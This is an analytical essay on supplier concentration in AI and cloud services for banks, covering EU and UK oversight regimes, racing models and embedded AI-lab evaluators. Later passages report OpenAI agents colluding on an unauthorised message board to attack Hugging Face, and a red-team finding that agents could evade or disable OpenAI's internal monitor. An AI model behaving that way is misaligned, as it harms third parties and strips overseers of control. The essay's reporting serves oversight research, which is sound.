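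The regime applies only to what a company supplies to the financial sector. *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, the government's July announcement, also notes that the law sets no limit on the number of suppliers. A parliamentary committee had wanted faster progress, recommending in January 2026 that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

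At least five corporate groups now answer to both the EU and British regimes: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Bloomberg. In January 2026, the EU authorities signed a memorandum with the three British regulators on how to cooperate in overseeing such suppliers. The agreement could spare suppliers from answering similar questions twice and help supervisors understand an outage that starts in one jurisdiction and reaches banks in the other.

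The United States has relied on guidance. The 2023 cloud study imposed no new requirements but proposed a steering group to coordinate regulators. Officials and industry then produced a shared vocabulary for cloud services, advice on contract terms and a plan for secure adoption, with work on concentration to follow, according to Moody's. The Treasury's *Financial Services Sector Risk Management Plan* describes joint groups that are preparing similar resources on AI. Federal bank regulators can also examine some companies that serve banks.

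The American approach puts no new fixed cost on suppliers, so it gives small ones no new reason to leave. But no agency has a register from which to calculate how many banks would stop operating if one supplier failed. The EU, UK and US regimes differ enough for researchers to compare cloud market shares under each over the next few years, provided someone collects the American data.

### The European Systemic Risk Board's advice on AI

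All of these regimes grew out of worries about outages. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report by advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), consider what else could go wrong when banks share AI suppliers. They list five sources of systemic risk:

- banks that fund slow-to-sell assets with money that customers can withdraw at once
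- many firms exposed to the same shock
- firms exposed to one another
- services that nobody else can provide
- borrowing that magnifies losses

They then ask which features of AI make each one worse. Concentration among providers adds to four of the five, and so does the use of similar models, even from different companies. Outage rules mainly address services that nobody else can provide. But if a shared model misjudges the same loans at many banks, losses can build up without any outage.

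The advisers think existing financial rules are likely to be enough if supervisors adjust them. For example, a bank that uses AI carelessly could have to hold more capital, meaning more of its owners' money to absorb losses. But they write that addressing concentration among AI providers or the uniformity of models may require fundamental changes beyond the current framework. These judgements are in tension, but the first seems to apply to the effects of AI on banks' balance sheets and the second to the suppliers. The ESRB and similar bodies can't regulate the suppliers because the suppliers aren't financial institutions.

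The 2025 list of critical suppliers under DORA includes telecoms companies, consultancies and data providers, so the report is too narrow when it describes DORA as applying to critical suppliers only for their cloud computing. Supervisors could therefore use DORA to oversee an AI developer without a new law. They would examine the resilience of its service, and DORA gives them no obvious way to deal with a model that is always available but often wrong.

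The advisers also say that openly available models could reduce dependence on a few providers, but could escape oversight and spread risks that nobody tracks. They add that an authority checking banks with the same commercial AI tools the banks use may miss the same problems. Cecchetti and colleagues would ideally have supervisors build their own tools, but because that is expensive, they suggest that authorities pool their resources.

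### Whether oversight favours the companies it covers

DORA and the UK regime contain no power to cap a supplier's market share. Supervisors could still change the market indirectly, in either direction.

Customers may read designation as a seal of approval. The London Stock Exchange Group and Google Cloud both welcomed their EU designations, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. A supplier can also ask to be designated, but the rule, reprinted by Springlex (2025), requires it to supply the information that shows it is critical. The interest of AI companies, as Andries described it, fits this pattern.

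One less worrying explanation is that a company that expects to join the list anyway has little to gain from complaining. Another is that a single overseer might persuade some banks to demand fewer audits of their own. Designation also carries no legal assurance of quality. Supervisors choose a company because its failure would do great harm, and a careful bank could treat that as a reason to spread its contracts. The FCA stresses that designation isn't the same as authorisation, and UK rules forbid a company to suggest that regulators have endorsed it.

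Nobody has yet measured whether listing suppliers as critical entrenches them. Some websites kept Google after the GDPR, which suggests that nervous customers prefer a large, familiar supplier even when the law gives it no special status. EU supervisors could use the registers to compare suppliers that only just qualified as critical with those that narrowly missed. If the listed suppliers then gained contracts faster, the list would be entrenching them.

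The direct cost of oversight, by contrast, falls on the largest suppliers, which pay fees based on their turnover and have to answer the overseer's questions, while small competitors pay nothing. Critics of AI rules complain about the opposite problem, a fixed cost that weighs more heavily on small firms.

The contract terms are more likely to hurt small suppliers, because they apply to suppliers of any size and each new bank customer can bring another audit. Large cloud companies have argued that repeated inspections of their data centres add little security, and they can offer standard reports or let several customers share an audit. There appears to be no study of how many small suppliers have given up financial customers because of DORA. The longer list of terms applies only to critical or important functions, so a new vendor can start with less important work, though a loan-screening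 vendor probably can't, because screening loans is a lender's main business.

The same terms help small customers against large suppliers. American institutions of every size told the US Treasury they had trouble negotiating with cloud companies. One early customer received a draft contract that would have let the provider end the service without notice. Some believed that European banks obtained audit rights more easily because their regulator required contracts to include them. A small lender that buys from a major AI company may get such terms only if regulation requires them.

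### Limited reach beyond Europe

Most of the largest suppliers are American, and the European authorities named some of them through their EU subsidiaries. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that some risk managers doubt how much control this gives regulators over cloud companies.

DORA gives European overseers some power over foreign parent companies. If a supplier outside the EU becomes critical, it must set up an EU subsidiary within twelve months, or EU financial firms may no longer use it. The overseer can also inspect sites abroad, but only if the company agrees and the local authorities don't object. The AWS outage of October 2025 began in Northern Virginia, so a European overseer would need Amazon's permission and no objection from the US government to inspect the systems there.

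A European subsidiary can't promise that its parent will keep selling a model, and it can't stop a foreign government from ordering a supplier to cut off customers. Concentration makes this problem worse only if the few remaining suppliers come from the same country. Having five US model developers to choose from would protect a European bank if one of them went bankrupt or had a technical fault, but would hardly protect it against a US export ban.

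### What exit plans and second suppliers cost

Exit plans are little help in a short outage. The US Treasury found that most cloud exit plans run over months to years, while the outages in the incident records lasted from about ten hours to a day, so a bank would normally have its service back long before it could switch suppliers. An exit plan is useful if a supplier goes bankrupt, raises its price sharply or withdraws a product, but only if the supplier gives enough warning. DORA's transition period provides that warning. Windsurf had less than five days when Anthropic cut its supply, and would have gained far more from such a clause than from a more detailed exit plan.

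Exit plans that look sound individually can also fail together, because each one assumes that another supplier has room for the bank. If three equal providers serve all the banks and one closes, the other two each need 50% more capacity. With ten equal providers, the remaining nine each need about 11% more. Such failures are therefore most likely in a concentrated market. Supervisors could check for this risk by adding up the capacity that the plans require and comparing the total with the spare capacity that suppliers report.

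A working backup protects against outages, but small firms can rarely justify the price. Suppose a lender has €10 million in yearly revenue and its AI supplier is unavailable 0.2% of the time, or about 17.5 hours a year. Even if the lender permanently lost all its revenue from those hours, the loss would be €20,000 a year. A second contract, tests of a second model and staff who know both would probably cost more. On the same assumptions, a bank with €10 billion in revenue could lose €20 million a year and could easily afford a backup.

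A lender deciding whether to arrange a backup doesn't account for the harm to everyone else when all lenders stop at once, which is a good argument for requiring backups. But requiring them of every firm would add another fixed cost. Small firms could respond by buying from an intermediary that arranges the backup for them, and intermediaries have economies of scale too. A rule against concentration among model developers might then increase concentration among intermediaries. The US Treasury has found that some small institutions reach the cloud through intermediaries, which may not offer the same backup options as the cloud companies.

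It makes more sense to begin with the firms whose failure would hurt the most people, such as clearing houses, which stand between the buyers and sellers of securities and other contracts and pay if one side can't. There are few clearing houses, and they can spread the cost of a second supplier over all their members. Alexander (2026), in *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors*, reports that risk officers and regulators see clearing houses' dependence on a few technology companies as an obstacle to resilience. Pressure to diversify works against concentration more directly than any other part of European supervision. It may do little for small cloud companies, though, because a clearing house that leaves one giant is likely to choose another.

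Capital requirements would cost larger banks more, so they would not push small banks towards large suppliers as a fixed cost does. Suppose supervisors followed the ESRB advisers' idea and made a bank hold extra capital equal to 0.1% of its assets if it relied on one AI supplier for a critical function and had no tested backup. If that capital costs the bank an extra 10% a year, a bank with €100 million in assets pays €10,000 and one with €100 billion pays €10 million. Either could avoid the charge by arranging and testing a backup. The charge would miss non-bank lenders that have no capital requirements, including many of the firms that now sell loans with AI.

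Keeping a second supplier should be cheaper for AI models than for cloud services, because the bank doesn't have to duplicate its whole system. It still has to test both models, keep both sets of instructions up to date and check that the two models don't run on the same cloud.

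## Evidence that fewer suppliers can be safer

A market with few suppliers may be safer in some ways, although supervisors who press clearing houses to spread their contracts assume that depending on a few suppliers is dangerous. A developer without close rivals can take its time, and inspectors can examine three companies more thoroughly than fifty. Large companies can also afford safeguards that small ones can't. If these advantages are big enough, concentrated supply does no net harm, even if safety rules cause it and customers do fail together.

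### Who bears the harm, and who has to hurry

A large provider has more to lose than a small one from an accident that damages the whole industry. Suppose a scandal over one company's model would lead customers to cut their spending on AI by €1 billion, and a safety team costing €2 million a year would lower the yearly chance of such a scandal by one percentage point. The team would save the industry €10 million a year on average. A provider with half the market would get €5 million of that, so it would hire the team, but one with 2% of the market would get only €200,000 and wouldn't. This incentive applies only to harm that reduces sales. If the software wrongly turns down a borrower, the provider loses nothing, whatever its market share.

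*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after any disaster. The number e, called enmity, measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. When μ is large, capability decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

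In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so its expected gain is εse/μ. Its expected loss is ε/n, from the added risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. The two are equal when s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, the teams choose full safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). With μ and e both equal to 1, it is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. The risk is higher with five teams because each is less likely to win, so lowering its own safety is less likely to cause a disaster.

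What the teams know also matters. The table applies the model's formulas to an enmity of 0.5.

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

In this model, knowledge never makes the race safer than ignorance and usually makes it more dangerous. A team that knows it is well ahead can take precautions without much risk of losing, but one that knows a rival is close behind cannot.

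Going from two teams to five raises the danger or leaves it at zero, except when skill matters a lot (μ above about 3.8) and each team knows only its own capability. Five teams are then safer than two, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom wins against four others. Armstrong and colleagues still conclude that having fewer teams usually helps, and they suggest encouraging groups to merge.

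### How far the racing model carries

In the model, a monopoly is safest. A lone team wins whatever it does, so it has no reason to cut safety and the chance of disaster is zero. But this result assumes that safety work only slows a team down. A real monopolist also saves money by skipping tests, and its customers have nowhere else to go. In *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, one reader pointed out that a system needs some safety to work at all, and another suggested adding a government regulator, which the model lacks.

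The model also can't test the claim that large providers bear more of the harm. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that every team gets a payoff of zero after a disaster, so a small team suffers as much as a large one. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead assumes that the risk falls only on the developer that skips precautions. In its model, safe developers pay an extra cost and move more slowly, and developers that ignore safety tend to win when the goal is close. When the goal is far away, other outcomes are possible, and a rule that suits one case can do harm in the other.

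AI developers may race even when a disaster would hit all of them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models rivals who each gain a lot by being first, and finds that they race however large the shared catastrophe would be, because waiting gives a developer little protection from a disaster its rival causes. Two developers are enough for a race, which weakens the argument for having two or three large providers instead of ten. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues instead that racing isn't in a developer's own interest, because it makes rivals more likely to race too and because people overestimate the prize.

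None of these models fits our loan-screening market well, because nobody wins the whole market by being first, and a vendor whose product misreads payslips can lose its contract the next year. The models fit the few companies at the frontier of AI much better, but even there, rivalry has sometimes pushed towards more safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" after Anthropic had announced such a programme. OpenAI would probably not have made that promise if it had been the only developer.

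### Competition and careful banks

Economists have debated the same question about banks since at least 1990, with far more data. That year, Michael Keeley published *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, a paper on why American banks had become more fragile. A licensed bank in a protected market expects years of good profits, which it loses if it fails. Economists call the value of those profits the bank's charter value.

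Suppose a bank can make a gamble that earns its owners €6 million half the time and ruins the bank otherwise. Deposit insurance repays the customers, so the owners lose only their future profits. If those profits are worth €10 million, the gamble loses €2 million on average and the owners refuse it. If new competitors reduce them to €4 million, the same gamble gains €1 million on average. Keeley found that banks with more market power held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors with their own money at stake thought those banks safer.

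John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò reversed the result in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005) by accounting for borrowers' choices. A bank with little competition charges more for loans. Borrowers who owe more interest need bigger profits to come out ahead, so they choose riskier projects and more of them default. More competition therefore makes banks safer in this model. In a later model by David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo (2010), which also includes the income that banks lose when rates fall, the risk of failure can first drop and then rise as the number of banks grows.

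*Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (2016), by Diana Zigraiova and Tomas Havranek, is a meta-analysis of 598 estimates from 31 studies. The average effect of competition on stability was close to zero, even after they corrected for journals' preference for striking results. Individual estimates differed widely, partly because researchers defined competition and stability in different ways. An average near zero can hide real effects in both directions, but it doesn't support a general rule that having fewer banks is safer, or that having more is.

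Both mechanisms have plausible counterparts in AI. A provider with long contracts and a good reputation has something like a charter value, and a start-up with three months of cash may gamble on an untested release. But a dominant provider can raise its prices, and a lender that pays more for its software might save money by having fewer employees check the software's answers. Nobody has measured either effect in AI. Unlike banks, AI providers have no deposit insurance, so their customers have more reason than depositors to watch for careless behaviour, though they may be unable to see it.

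### What outside assessors can now see

The more practical argument for fewer suppliers concerns inspection, which changed quickly in 2026. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

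METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three investigators learned in six days at OpenAI's offices after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught this, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo also points out that risk often depends as much on a company's procedures and controls, which nobody can examine through a testing account, as on the model.

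In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team and compared the arrangement to bank supervisors' practice of stationing examiners inside large banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace. METR publishes its own conclusions, though Anthropic can require some redactions.

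Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the first results, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could not discuss. Anthropic wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a reasonable concern in the racing model, where the two-team risk at μ = 5 rises from 3.0% to 9.7% when each team learns the other's capability. But the redactions also mean that the public has to trust METR's conclusions without seeing much of the evidence, as investors do with a credit rating.

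OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, and the terms differ considerably.

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch it | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
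| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks, no payment, no publication about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside the models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and its unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

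In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

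Bank examiners have a legal right to enter banks, while METR entered Anthropic by invitation. If there are only three laboratories to inspect, an assessor that falls out with one loses a third of the laboratories it could inspect, which gives each laboratory bargaining power. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. A legal right of entry would stop companies from controlling access, but it would require more regulation.

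### What three weeks inside OpenAI found

The best evidence that deep inspection finds problems comes from a smaller exercise. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), David Rein of METR and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, describe spending three weeks in July and August stress-testing the system OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents for misconduct. They read the company's code, the monitor's instructions and internal documents, interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers, and gave OpenAI a 61-page report.

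Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reports METR's estimate that only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring. METR also found several ways an agent could, in principle, have avoided the monitor or switched it off. OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs at all when METR's test began. OpenAI has since announced that it fixed every flaw affecting its working safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes.

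This supports the inspection argument, because two outsiders with good access found in three weeks what a well-funded company had missed. It is also evidence against trusting a leading provider to find its own faults. The test covered the system as of 21 July, so it can't show how good the monitoring is now.

### Whether the same scrutiny could reach fifty providers

Apollo's assessment took six people four months, or two person-years. Assessing fifty providers this way every year would take a hundred people, and keeping a resident team of six, the size of METR's, at each would take three hundred. People who can do this work are scarce, and the laboratories compete for them with much higher salaries. Three providers would need eighteen residents, which is feasible.

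The monitoring test took much less work, with two people spending three weeks on it. Fifty such tests would take 300 weeks of work, or about seven people working for a year. The exercise that produced the most concrete findings is therefore also the one that could cover a larger market. Later tests might take longer because the easiest flaws would be gone. Each company would also have to open its code to the testers and make a dozen staff available for interviews.

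Most providers also don't need resident experts. A vendor that builds loan-screening software on someone else's model has no training run to inspect. An assessor would check the software's accuracy, its data and how employees review the results, which ordinary auditors could learn to do. The need for resident experts grows with the number of companies that train the most capable models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered four of those companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in a single pilot, and each gave METR access to its most capable internal models.

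Using so few assessors has its own risk. METR has now worked inside several of the leading companies, so if its methods miss some type of misbehaviour, they will miss it in all of those companies. This common-cause failure among inspectors could happen even if the model developers were independent of one another. OpenAI chose four organisations with different methods, which gives some protection, unlike relying on three credit rating agencies that were all paid by the same source.

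### Size and safeguards

The claim that large providers have better safeguards is the easiest to check, but it has the most mixed evidence. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies in its *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, eight independent experts used public information and companies' questionnaire answers to grade eight developers on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. On the American scale, an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

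| Developer | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | D | 1.17 |
| Z.ai | D | 1.12 |
| Meta | D | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | D | 1.02 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.98 |

The three developers that most financial firms use had the three best scores, which fits the argument. But Meta and Alibaba, which operate in most or all layers of the AI supply chain and had many times Anthropic's revenue, came sixth and last. Meta scored about the same as Z.ai, a far smaller Chinese developer. A company's choices seem to matter more than its resources.

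Companies score higher on the index for publishing their policies, so a careful company that publishes little gets a poor grade. All eight developers are large by the standards of the loan-screening market, so the index can't show how their safeguards compare with those of a vendor with twenty customers. The index also measures practices, not accidents, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face seven months after the company received the second-best score.

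Better safeguards would outweigh the danger of joint failure only if they made a shared provider about fifty times more reliable, under the earlier calculation where harm grows with the square of the number of firms affected. Grades of C+ and D can't be converted into a ratio of failure rates, but nothing in them suggests a fiftyfold difference. A smaller improvement would be enough if harm grows more slowly or if the old systems already failed together.

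A protected market position may also weaken the safeguards, as in Burnat and Davidson's model of locked-in customers, unless a regulator orders audits and is willing to act on the findings.

### What AI safety rules have prevented so far

There appears to be no published estimate of the accidents, losses or deaths that AI safety rules have prevented. The duties that would matter most to the small lender have not taken effect, and the oldest duties on model developers, the EU's, have applied for only sixteen months.

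The one large incident in that time was an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which happened even though OpenAI was subject to both the European and the Californian duties. This doesn't prove the rules useless, because nobody knows what OpenAI would have done without them, and accidents that a rule prevents leave no record. A fairer test would compare similar companies inside and outside a rule, but the five to eight companies at the frontier are too few for that.

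Nearly all the visible improvements of 2026 came from voluntary commitments. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent evaluators, and public alarm over the Hugging Face attack added pressure. The flaws that Rein and Kaufman found are the clearest example of a benefit from scrutiny, but even that benefit is hard to quantify. Extending the monitor to all eligible and ineligible traffic would add 6% to 25% of the total. The harm this would prevent depends on how often agents misbehave and how often the monitor detects it, and the exercise was not designed to measure either.

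If a law made such inspections compulsory, assessors could record how many serious flaws they found at each company, how long the repairs took, and whether the same flaws came back a year later. Those records would give the first real estimate of how much safer a rule makes a provider, which the break-even calculations need. If the assessors inspected some small providers too, the records would also show whether large providers are more careful.
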